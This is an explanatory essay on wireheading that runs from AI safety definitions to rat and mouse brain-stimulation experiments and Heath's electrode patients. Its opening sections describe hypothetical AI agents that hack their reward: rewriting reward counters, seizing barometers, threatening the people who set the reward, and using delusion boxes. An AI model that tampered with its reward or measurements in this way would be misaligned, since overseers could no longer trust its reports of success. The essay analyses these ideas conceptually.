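# Wireheading: False Reward in Animals, People and Machines

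## What wireheading means and what reward evolved to do

Wireheading is the direct triggering of a reward system, without the activity that the reward normally follows. For example, a laboratory rat with a thin electrode in its brain can press a lever to send a small current into tissue that normally responds to things like food. The rat then presses the lever again, because the current has activated the brain system that strengthens successful behaviour, even though the rat has eaten nothing.

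A reward signal is the activity in a brain, or the number in a machine, that makes the behaviour just before it more likely to happen again. A reward system is the set of parts that produce this signal and learn from it. In the narrow sense, wireheading means stimulating a brain's reward system directly. The name comes from the wire of the implanted electrode originally used to do this. In the broad sense, it means getting any reward signal without bringing about what the signal stands for. Heroin arguably fits both senses, since it acts on the reward system chemically, while a forged banknote fits only the broad one.

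The forger and the heroin user both obtain what is called counterfeit utility, a reward signal that registers success when the outcome it stands for has not happened. Economists use "utility" to mean how good an outcome is for someone in particular, so an outcome that is good for a forger may be bad for everyone who accepts his notes.

The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines the term narrowly as artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure, and more broadly as any method that maximizes a good feeling while failing to realize what we value. Both definitions involve pleasure, but the entry also mentions some evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct. If so, most forms of wireheading that people have imagined would only drive a person to continue, without making that person happy. It is therefore safer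 to define reward by its effect on behaviour and to treat whether it feels good as a separate question.

### From electrodes to banknotes

The broad sense developed among people thinking about artificial intelligence. In his March 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that goal-seeking machines would have reason to protect their goals. He also considered the worry that they might instead trigger their own reward directly, as the rats did. He compared the rat pressing its lever to an alcoholic taking a drink and to a chess program that raises its own count of wins without playing. The paper behind the lecture, as quoted on the Alignment Forum, describes pleasure more generally as "the experiential correlate of an assessment of high utility". Neurochemicals mediate that pleasure, and people can manipulate them.

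All of these cases involve a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what someone wants. The tally stands in for games won, and the pleasure stands in for things going well. It may be possible to change any proxy without changing what it stands for.

In this form, the idea applies to more than brains. Tim Tyler's essay on machine intelligence, *The Wirehead Problem*, starts with agents who have short-circuited their reward systems to get pleasurable sensations without doing anything useful, then applies the idea to money. Society uses money to encourage productive work, but some people print it or rob banks instead. People can also forge products, reputations, qualifications, citizenship and identities. Tyler also points out that a wirehead may remain active. A heroin user, for example, has to find money for the next dose and may turn to crime to get it.

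The bank robber fits this group less well, because his notes are genuine and someone else supplied goods or labour for them. Theft moves money to the wrong person without changing the total, whereas forgery creates a false signal by adding claims on goods that nobody has produced. Both separate the reward from the work, which is enough for Tyler's purpose.

The fullest list of examples is in Yampolskiy (2014), *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines wireheading as "triggering the reward system directly, instead of performing actions impacting the environment". His classic human example is drugs, including caffeine and nicotine as well as heroin. Crediting Omohundro, he says a looser definition makes clear how common wireheading is, and he gives five examples of what he calls counterfeit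 utility production.

Money measures the value of goods and services, but a forger makes it without supplying either. Exam marks are meant to measure what a student understands, but a student can change them by bribing the teacher or breaking into the school's computer. Teachers have also cheated where their own pay depended on the scores. Product reviews guide buyers, so some companies and authors pay for good ones without improving the product. A firm spends money to build its brand's reputation, and the maker of a fake handbag uses the brand to charge more. Contraception lets people have the pleasure of sex without conceiving children.

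In four of these five examples, the signal is outside the brain's reward system, printed on paper, sewn into a label, kept in a school's records or posted on a shop's website. A society uses the signal to decide who gets what, and it works because other people read it and act on it. For example, an employer hires the student with high marks, and a shopper buys the blender with five stars.

The forger's reward system doesn't misfire, either. When he buys dinner with a false note, the dinner is real, and his brain responds to it exactly as if he had paid honestly. By his own standard, he has gained real utility. The restaurant owner is left with the counterfeit, which also harms others who rely on the currency. The rat differs from the forger because it both produces the false signal and learns from it.

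A society can defend itself against wireheading by having some people check others. It prints banknotes that are hard to copy, and it pays detectives and exam invigilators. Tyler thinks measures like these usually keep wireheads a minority, and he names police surveillance as a main one. That seems right for forgers, but it is much less obvious what could do the same job inside a single brain, where the checking and the cheating happen in the same tissue.

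Yampolskiy's definition also fits his own list rather badly. A forger acts on the environment at every step, since he needs a press, ink and somebody to accept the notes. Yampolskiy says the examples share an absence of productive behaviour, and that the people involved "fail to benefit the society". This is true of the forger and the cheat, but it is a strange thing to say of a couple using a condom, who have taken nothing from anyone. Yampolskiy has switched, without saying so, from judging behaviour by what a society needs to judging it by what evolution favoured.

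Because Yampolskiy judges wireheading by its lack of productive behaviour, he concludes that people object to it on grounds of economic scarcity. He expects the objection to weaken if intelligent machines could supply almost unlimited wealth, since a person in permanent electrical bliss would then burden nobody. This follows only if lost production was the whole objection. He also quotes people who object that a civilization of contented wireheads would have no art, love or scientific discovery, which greater wealth would not remedy.

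Another kind of false reward leaves the reward system alone and feeds it false evidence. Yampolskiy calls this indirect wireheading, and his examples include pornography, films and video games. A person sees or hears signs of a desirable state of the world, and the reward system responds correctly to those signs. The equivalent thought experiment for machines is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite what it observes, including its reward. Hibbard notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the comparison with the rat is precise only for agents that have a reward signal, but he finds the delusion box a natural way to extend the term "wireheading" to other agents. An agent that hides the real world from itself so that it will believe its goal is achieved is acting much like the rat pressing the lever.

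### Attempts at a sharper definition

By this point, the word "wireheading" risks covering every bad incentive. If it did, we wouldn't need it, because economists already call that larger class Goodhart's law. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, tries to define the term more narrowly. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. The AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter. It is also wireheading if it threatens the people who decide what the counter receives, or seizes the world's barometers and sets them all to read high. Armstrong says the same of an AI that builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, even though the pressure inside the domes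 really does rise.

Now suppose that the AI fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide. Pressure rises and the result is catastrophic, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as the goal it was pursuing. By his definition, an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal that someone intended the channel to measure, and the channel stops measuring that goal as a result. "Narrow" means that the channel is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is compared with the atmosphere.

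Armstrong admits that the boundary is blurred. If the small domes grew until they merged into one dome around the planet, he would not call the result wireheading, so the answer must change somewhere along the way. A reader commented on the essay that the puzzle is less serious than it looks, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build the medium-sized domes. That is a fair point about which machines we are likely to meet, but it doesn't settle whether medium-sized domes would count as wireheading.

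Armstrong criticizes an older definition, under which an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, measured against reality, and a substitute utility, measured against its own model of reality. A heroin user fits this definition because the drug changes the brain's estimate of how things are going without changing how they are actually going. The carbon dioxide example can fit too. If the AI's model of the air leaves out which gases are in it, the poisoned atmosphere counts as a perfect success in the model even though it is a disaster. Armstrong takes this as a sign that the definition is too general, almost as broad as Goodhart's law.

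The definition is also too narrow, at least for Yampolskiy's list. It leaves out the forger, who knows that the note is false and the dinner is real, and so has no gap in his own model of reality to exploit. Armstrong's definition includes him, because banknotes are a narrow channel compared with all the goods and services in an economy. It also sensibly separates cheating from teaching to the test. A student who alters the marks in the school's computer is wireheading, because he has seized the measuring channel. Drilling pupils for the test is a Goodhart problem, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading, because teachers use drilling and memorization anyway.

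Another reply to the essay proposed replacing "wireheading" with "reward hacking" for machines, and dividing it into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in how its designers specified the reward. In reward tampering, it changes the process that computes the reward. Armstrong's wireheading would then be a kind of tampering that targets whatever measures the goal. The newer terms describe more clearly what went wrong in a machine, but they presuppose a designer who specified something, and they are of little use for rats or drinkers.

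A related limit of Armstrong's definition is that something counts as wireheading only if somebody had a goal beyond the measurement. He half acknowledges this when he says that wireheading is in the eye of the beholder. If all we wanted from a game-playing program was a high score, a program that gets one by any trick has done what we asked.

### What a reward can be for

A school intends its marks to measure learning, so a mark that doesn't reflect learning is false. Natural selection has no plans, so nobody intended sweetness to measure sugar. Yampolskiy writes as if evolution had meant to couple pleasure with the exchange of DNA to promote reproduction, and many biologists talk the same way for convenience. If a brain's reward can be false, some fact other than an intention must determine what that reward is supposed to measure.

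The philosopher Ruth Millikan offered an account of biological function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a trait's function is the effect by which earlier copies of the trait helped their bearers survive and reproduce, which explains why the trait still exists. Philosophers often call this its selected function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because only pumping helped our ancestors survive.

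Millikan's account allows a thing to fail at its function, as any theory of false reward must. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. A thing can even have a function it rarely performs. Hardly any sperm reach an egg, but their function is to fertilize eggs because the few that did so account for all later sperm.

The pleasure of sweet food is an example. For most of human history, sweetness came from things like ripe fruit and honey, which contain energy. People who found it rewarding ate more of these foods and, on average, left more descendants. The selected function of the sweet reward is therefore to get us to eat food that contains energy. A sweetener without calories triggers the reward signal without providing the energy that explains why the signal evolved. The signal is then false in a biological sense, which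 doesn't require that anyone designed it.

Deciding how much to include in the description of a function is harder, and philosophers have argued about it for decades, usually using a frog as the example. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these were mostly flies, but in a laboratory they may be lead pellets. The function of the snap could be to catch small dark things, to catch flies, or to leave more offspring. If it is to catch small dark things, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made no mistake.

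The same choice comes up for reward. If the sweet signal is for eating sweet things, no sweetener can be a counterfeit, but if it is for leaving descendants, even real sugar is a counterfeit for anyone who has already eaten enough. It is more useful to say that the signal is for getting energy, because that is how it helped our ancestors, and a nutritionist can check whether a food provides energy. But the evolutionary history does not require this reading, and someone who prefers another will count different things as counterfeits.

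A trait's function can also change over time. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) that a trait's function is the effect that has maintained it in recent generations, whatever first caused it to spread. A reward that evolved for one reason may persist for another, or for several at once. This matters little for sugar but a good deal for sex, because selection may have maintained sexual reward for effects besides conception.

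None of this implies that any animal pursues fitness, its own success in leaving descendants. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that we should think of organisms as executing their adaptations, not maximizing their fitness. An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it worked in past conditions, and the organism carries it out even when conditions have changed. A child who reaches for a sweet is doing something that helped her distant ancestors survive and reproduce, and she would do so even if sweets shortened lives.

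The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) outlines how reward signals came to track fitness. The simplest animals have reflexes, such as withdrawing from heat. More complex ones learn by reinforcement. For example, a crayfish shocked in one part of its tank learns to avoid that part. Selection only has to get the basic rewards and punishments roughly right, because learning extends them to the places and actions that tend to come before them. Lineages with poorly suited rewards leave fewer descendants, so over many generations the rewards that best fit survival and reproduction remain.

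Tomasik also offers what he calls a speculative explanation for why false reward isn't everywhere in nature. Most animals don't know how to fake their own reward signals. They can find a false reward by accident, for example by eating a plant that contains a drug, but if the plant is common enough for long enough, selection will favour animals that find it less rewarding. He adds that an animal that never became bored or sated might stay at a single source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst, so selection would also favour animals whose rewards fade with repetition.

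If this is right, the most successful false rewards should be recent ones, because selection works over many generations and refined drugs and calorie-free sweeteners have existed for very few. But this argument is only about what selection would do given time, so it doesn't show that any particular old pleasure is sound.

The evolutionary explanation of a reward also doesn't settle what anyone has reason to care about. Tomasik says that spreading his genes is not the purpose of his life and has no ethical importance to him, and most people who use contraception would presumably agree. A signal can be false by the standard of selected function and still be entirely satisfactory to the person who has it. Millikan's theory explains what a reward is for in the sense that a heart is for pumping, but it doesn't imply that anyone should pursue that function.

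### How a reward signal changes behaviour

The usual account of how rewards teach starts from the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or now expected and the reward expected before. In the theory of reinforcement learning, which computer scientists and neuroscientists share, the formula is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's situation a moment ago, s′ is its situation now, and r is the reward it received in the step between them. V(s) is the value of s, meaning all the future reward the learner expects from then on, and V(s′) is the value of s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The result, δ (delta), is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

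Suppose a thirsty monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice, with a reward of 1. Let s be the moment just before the juice and s′ the moment just after. No more reward follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so V(s) is also 0, and the error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. V(s) then goes up by some fraction of δ. If the fraction is one half, V(s) is 0.5 after the first trial and 0.75 after the second, while the error on successive trials falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Over many trials V(s) approaches 1 and δ approaches 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the juice stops changing the monkey's expectation even though it is as good as it was on the first trial.

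Meanwhile, the error has moved to the tone. The table uses γ = 1 for simplicity and gives the wait between trials a value of zero, because the monkey cannot predict when the next tone will come.

| Moment | r | V(s) | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice arrives, after learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone sounds, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
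| Juice fails to arrive, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in monkeys, in cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The cells fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the burst came at the cue instead, and firing dipped if the expected juice did not come. Researchers again dispute how well the formula captures what dopamine does. Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine release in mice fitted a rule for tracing rewards back to their causes better than it fitted prediction error. Defenders of prediction error have answered that suitable versions of the formula can explain much of the same evidence.

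The formula has no term for calories or descendants. The signal from the taste pathway goes in as r, so a sweetener that delivers the same r as sugar gives the same result. The error term, δ, doesn't detect fakes either, because it measures only the difference between the reward expected and the reward received. Once the monkey has learned to expect the false juice, δ is 0 as long as the juice arrives on time. Exposing the fake requires other information, such as the state of the body an hour later or a person's knowledge of what is in the bottle.

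This single number does not separate the parts of reward. "Wanting" is the pull towards a reward, which shows in how hard an animal will work to get it. "Liking" is the pleasure of having it. Both words are in quotation marks because they refer to brain processes, which may not match what a person would say about their desires.

We have to ask the same four questions to compare cases as different as a rat at a lever, a patient with an electrode, a smoker, someone stirring sweetener into coffee, a couple using contraception, a customer of Nozick's imaginary experience machine and a program that edits its own score. What does the reward signal normally stand for? Where is the link between the signal and the world broken? Does anything in the brain, the rest of the body or other people detect the fake? And by whose standard is it a fake: natural selection's, a designer's, a society's or the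 recipient's?

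## Rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation

In late 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had just joined McGill University in Montreal, put an electrode into the wrong part of a rat's brain. He had little experience of surgery, and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, was teaching him to do implants. They were aiming at the reticular formation, a part of the midbrain that helps control sleep and waking, to find out whether rats would seek or avoid a current there. An X-ray showed the electrode well forward of its target, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). The rat died before anyone could examine its brain, so the exact position of the tip remains uncertain.

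Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's own account. Whenever the rat entered corner A of a large box, Olds sent a mild current into its brain. The rat kept coming back to corner A, and Olds at first took this for curiosity. The next day he gave it a pulse for each step towards corner B, and it reached that corner within five minutes. It then learned to turn right in a T-shaped maze for current, and to turn left when Olds switched sides. Finally he kept food from the rat for 24 hours, put mash at the end of both arms, and turned on the current when the rat was halfway down the right one. Every time, the rat stopped at the halfway point and did not go on to the food.

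To measure the effect, Olds and Milner needed a Skinner box, a cage that counts how often an animal presses a lever. The laboratory didn't have one, so Milner built it. The first rat took a few minutes to learn and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. They published their results as Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The septal area is towards the front of the brain, and it then seemed the most rewarding place to stimulate.

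### Pressing rates, mazes and the electrified grid

Olds (1958) described the method in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. He screwed a small plastic block to the rat's skull. The block held a pair of silver wires, a hundredth of an inch thick and bare only at the tips, that ran down into the brain. When the rat stepped on a pedal, current flowed for at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. It got no other reward for pressing, and only the rat could turn the current on.

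Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening it could look out of. After that it pressed five times an hour or less. Olds could recognize a rewarding site by a rate of 200 or more presses an hour, and a punishing one by a rat that pressed two or three times and never again. He placed 76 electrodes more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain. Of these, 36 made rats return for more stimulation, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 had neither effect.

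Lever-pressing rates varied widely between brain sites. They were highest for stimulation of the midbrain and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst and hormones.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
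| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

The pressing rates in this table depend partly on how many reward cells lie within reach of the electrode tip, so they don't reliably rank how good the current was. In the hypothalamus, a stronger current usually made rats press faster, presumably because it reached more of those cells. At one septal site, the rat reached its full rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150. Olds inferred that this electrode had a thin band of reward cells beside it and neutral tissue all around.

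Rats also did not always seek the highest current they could get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered identical pulses, but pressing one slightly raised the current for the next pulse and pressing the other lowered it. The two rats whose records they plotted kept switching levers during sessions of four and six hours, holding the current within a fairly narrow range. A rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation is therefore a poor model of an agent that maximizes a number.

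Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the current was a reward at all. An excited animal in a small box with a big pedal might press the pedal whatever it was trying to do. Or perhaps each pulse left something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. Olds tested these ideas in a maze with hungry rats, some running for food and some for current. The rats running for current learned almost as quickly as those running for food and ended up just as fast. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They'd had no current since the day before, so an itch left by the last pulse can't explain why they ran faster.

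Olds then measured how much pain a rat would accept for stimulation. It could stimulate itself three times at one lever, and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more pulses at another. He raised the shock until the rat would no longer cross. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article written at Caltech, Olds reported that well-fed rats accepted four times as much shock for stimulation as rats that had gone 24 hours without food accepted for a meal. The comparison is only with one day's hunger, and a rat closer to starvation might accept much more shock for food.

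### What the current stood in for

Sweetness reaches the reward system through the tongue, so what it normally signals is fairly clear. A current in the hypothalamus bypasses the sense organs, and what it signals depends on which cells the electrode happens to reach. Olds looked for clues by changing what the rats needed. At one site, a hungry rat pressed three times as often as when it was full, but only at a current of 10 microamperes. At another, in the caudate nucleus, a castrated rat pressed for 15 microamperes when its blood testosterone was high, but not even for 55 when it was low. Across 16 rats, the sites where hunger increased pressing tended to be those where testosterone reduced it.

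Olds concluded that the reward system has partly separate divisions for food, sex and other needs. If so, the stimulation gave some of his rats a false signal about food and others a false signal about sex.

At many of the sites where rats pressed the lever fastest, stimulation made them eat more, whereas a current that imitated the effect of a meal should have made them eat less. The stimulation seems to have acted more like the first taste of food than like a full stomach, which would fit a signal for "wanting" better than one for satisfaction. In 1971, however, Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found sites where rats stimulated themselves but the current made them neither eat nor drink. Thompson takes this as evidence for a reward system partly separate from the circuits for particular needs. Rats can't describe what they feel, so finding out whether such currents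 feel pleasant requires asking human patients.

### Whether the rats starved

The popular version of these experiments is partly true, for some rats under some conditions. In it, the rats gave up food, sex and sleep for the lever and pressed until they died. A teaching text from ENS Lyon, a French university, describes a rat that stimulates itself without a break and no longer takes time to eat.

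The claim that the rats gave up sleep is the weakest part of the story. The first rat left corner A after several visits and fell asleep. Olds later left rats with the pedal for 48 hours. One, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours before it slept, then went back to pressing at the same rate.

None of the experiments in this section offered a rat a mate, so they can't tell us whether it would have given up sex.

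Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) studied how access to brain stimulation affected hungry rats' pressing for food in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. Olds described a similar experiment in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. His rats could press for food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When they could press for current in the same box, they gave up food almost entirely, and Olds wrote that they would have starved to death if the experimenter had not stepped in. He did not say where their electrodes were, and rats soon have enough of the current at some sites.

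The feeding schedule also matters. When a rat can eat for only 45 minutes a day, every minute it spends pressing for stimulation is lost from its only mealtime. A rat with food always at hand can press for hours and still eat. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left one rat with a working lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. A rat without water dies within days, so this one must have been drinking, and it could hardly have kept up that rate for nearly three weeks without food and sleep. The average rate left time for both. If the rat pressed once a second while at the lever, it was there only about half the time.

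For the rats that gave up food, the current was a false reward by the standards of both natural selection and survival. Their hunger must have grown from day to day, but it may not have done much to make them eat. At some of the hypothalamic sites that Olds tested, hungry rats pressed more for current, so hunger could have sent them back to the lever instead of to the food.

Recent stimulation also affects the choice. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats received some free stimulation before choosing between water and more stimulation in a T-maze. They chose stimulation when tested immediately or after a short delay, but water after a long delay. In these rats, at least, the preference for stimulation was partly a temporary after-effect of the previous dose.

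### Satiation and tolerance

Yampolskiy claims that direct stimulation never loses its appeal. This could mean that its effect doesn't weaken over weeks of use, unlike the effect of a drug when a user develops tolerance. It could also mean that an animal never gets enough in one session, whereas it gets full when it eats a meal.

The evidence mostly supports him on tolerance. Olds's rats, pressing for an hour a day, usually kept the same rate for as many days or months as he tested them. But rats can only press so fast, so at a strong current the reward could lose some of its force before the pressing slowed. The septal rat that reached its full rate at 10 microamperes is a better test. Olds ran it through the whole range of currents every day for eight months, and it never needed more than 10 microamperes to start pressing.

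Whether rats became sated depended on where the electrode was. When Olds moved rats from one-hour sessions to 24-hour ones, those with hypothalamic electrodes pressed for as long as they physically could, while those with forebrain electrodes slowed down early. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session and only 1,000 times in a 24-hour session. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, reported the same difference between sites. The appetite for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the side of the hypothalamus, often seemed "relatively insatiable", while rats with electrodes elsewhere usually became sated.

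Yampolskiy's claim is therefore too general. It fits the rats stimulated in the hypothalamus, which made the experiments famous, but not many of the others. Tomasik suggests that selection would favour rewards that fade with repetition, which may be relevant here. Stimulating the septal area seems to preserve some of that fading, while stimulating the hypothalamus seems to bypass it, though Olds's results do not show how.

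### The fibres that carry the signal

An electrode activates whatever lies close to its tip, and the rat's medial forebrain bundle has at least 50 components. The bundle stretches from the base of the forebrain to the hindbrain, and some of its fibres belong to dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Drugs that block dopamine make rats work less for the current, and drugs that increase it make them work more, so for a long time the obvious explanation was that the current activated the dopamine fibres directly.

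Pallikaras and Shizgal explain why the current probably does not work mainly by firing dopamine fibres directly. Dopamine fibres are thin and lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction in many nerves, so short pulses of current do not fire them easily. Researchers worked out that the fibres that made the current rewarding are fast, easily excited and covered in myelin, so they cannot be dopamine fibres.

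The series-circuit hypothesis reconciled the two findings. It proposed that the current fires the myelinated fibres, which excite the dopamine neurons, and that these neurons produce the entire reward signal.

Testing this hypothesis required a better measure than pressing rate, which depends on both the strength of the reward and the effort of getting it. Shizgal's group made rats hold down a lever for a set total time to earn each train of pulses. They varied the required time and the frequency of the pulses, which sets the strength of the reward, and recorded what share of its time the rat spent working. Plotted against pulse frequency and required time, this share forms a surface that the group calls the reward mountain. If a drug makes each pulse more effective at producing reward, the rat will work as hard for a lower frequency, and the mountain shifts along the frequency axis. If the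 drug acts at a later stage, for example by making the work seem less of an effort, the rat will accept a longer required time, and the mountain shifts along the time axis.

The group gave rats a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer after neurons release it. When the rats worked for electrical stimulation, the drug shifted the mountain along the cost axis in seven of ten rats and along the strength axis in none. When rats worked for light that fired their dopamine neurons directly, the drug changed their behaviour differently. This is hard to explain if the electrical signal must always pass through the dopamine neurons, because the drug should then have acted at the same stage in both cases.

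Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore favour a convergence model, in which the myelinated fibres and the dopamine neurons carry reward signals along separate routes that meet further on, where the brain evaluates and pursues rewards. They admit that the method can't distinguish between the later stages at which the drug might act. If the model is right, the reward system can be artificially activated in at least two places, and blocking one would not necessarily block the other.

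### Mice that stimulate themselves with light

Optogenetics can stimulate dopamine neurons without stimulating the other cells around them, which an electrode cannot do. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron, and laser light sent through an optical fibre in the brain then makes those neurons fire. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice quickly learned to press a lever for this stimulation. Their pressing did not decline as they received more of it, whereas pressing for food declines as mice get more food.

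The formula for prediction error suggests why. If bursts of dopamine carry the error δ, the laser creates a positive error whatever the mouse expects. Juice stops changing a monkey's expectations once the monkey can predict it, but the laser would raise the value the mouse assigns to the lever with every press. This explanation assumes that dopamine signals prediction error, which is disputed.

A group in Geneva tested whether light alone could produce something like addiction. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) used a laser to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain. For 12 days, mice could earn up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and they were soon reaching the limit within an hour. The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a half-second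 foot shock, preceded by a warning cue. They ran the same test on mice pressing for cocaine and for sugar water. They counted a mouse as persisting if its intake fell by less than 20 per cent, and as giving up if it fell by more than 80 per cent.

| Reward | Mice | Persisted | Gave up | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

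The experimenters had set the shock at a level that would stop mice from pressing for sugar, and these mice had as much ordinary food as they wanted. The sugar result is therefore a baseline, and can't show that the shock would stop mice from pressing for every natural reward. The difference between light and cocaine is more informative. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation of dopamine neurons may be more addictive than any drug, but they tested only one dose of cocaine, which also acts more slowly than a laser.

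The reason a third of the mice gave up the light is less clear. Before the shocks began, these mice had taken as many stimulations as the rest and worked about as hard for them, and a separate test found no difference in sensitivity to pain. But the mice that persisted had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. When the experimenters quieted that region with a drug in a new group, only 5 of 16 mice persisted, compared with 14 of the same 16 without the drug.

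The Geneva group followed this up in 2018, as summarized in Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018). About 60 per cent of the mice kept pressing the lever despite the shocks, and the rest gave up. In the mice that persisted, the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, an area involved in voluntary action, had grown stronger. Weakening these connections made persistent mice less willing to risk a shock, and strengthening them made the others carry on pressing. Both changes lasted for six days. These results show that the connections can cause the persistence, but they don't explain why two weeks' use of the same laser strengthened them in only some mice. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022), mice could take cocaine at the risk of a shock. Again only a fraction persisted,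 with signs of stronger connections in the dorsal striatum.

A Chinese group has since found the same split and traced part of it to another region, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which helps animals react to threats. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded less activity there during the shock sessions in the mice that persisted. When they quieted the region with a drug, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. When they activated it in other mice, the number fell from 12 to 7 out of 24. Every mouse took the test without the drug first, but practice alone could hardly explain why the two groups changed in opposite directions. Neither treatment changed how much the mice pressed when there were no shocks, so the colliculus seems to affect how much a shock deters a mouse without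 changing how strongly the light attracts it.

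## People with electrodes in their reward systems

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes deep into patients' brains in 1950, three years before Olds misplaced his electrode in a rat. Heath had earlier evaluated operations that removed pieces of the cortex to treat mental illness, and found that they blunted patients' emotions without relieving their symptoms. According to his biographer Lone Frank, interviewed in History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster*, Heath wanted to correct abnormal activity in deeper regions without destroying anything. He mainly wanted to treat schizophrenia, which he thought left people unable to feel pleasure.

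The programme lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients, according to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000). Patients' symptoms tended to return when the current stopped. Heath therefore gave a few of them buttons to stimulate themselves, as Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two patients and concluded that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. For 17 weeks he had a small device that stimulated several sites in his brain and counted his presses for each. José Delgado, who also implanted electrodes in patients, retold the case in *Physical Control of the Mind*. The man pressed the septal button most. He said it made him feel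 "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one, and he often became impatient and anxious.

The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that irritated him. He felt that the current was about to bring back a memory, and he kept pressing, hoping to recall it. Olds could not have known if one of his rats pressed its lever for a similar reason.

### Patient B-19

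In his most notorious experiment, Heath tried to make a gay man heterosexual. The man, known only as B-19, was 24. He had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression, according to *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972). He was also in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, which draws on a second paper Heath published in 1972. At the time, the American Psychiatric Association still listed homosexuality as a disorder, and some doctors were giving gay men electric shocks to try to make them heterosexual.

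Heath planned to use the current as a reward for learning. If B-19 felt pleasure from it during heterosexual activity, he might come to enjoy the activity without the current. Olds had steered a rat across a box in much the same way, by giving it a pulse for each step.

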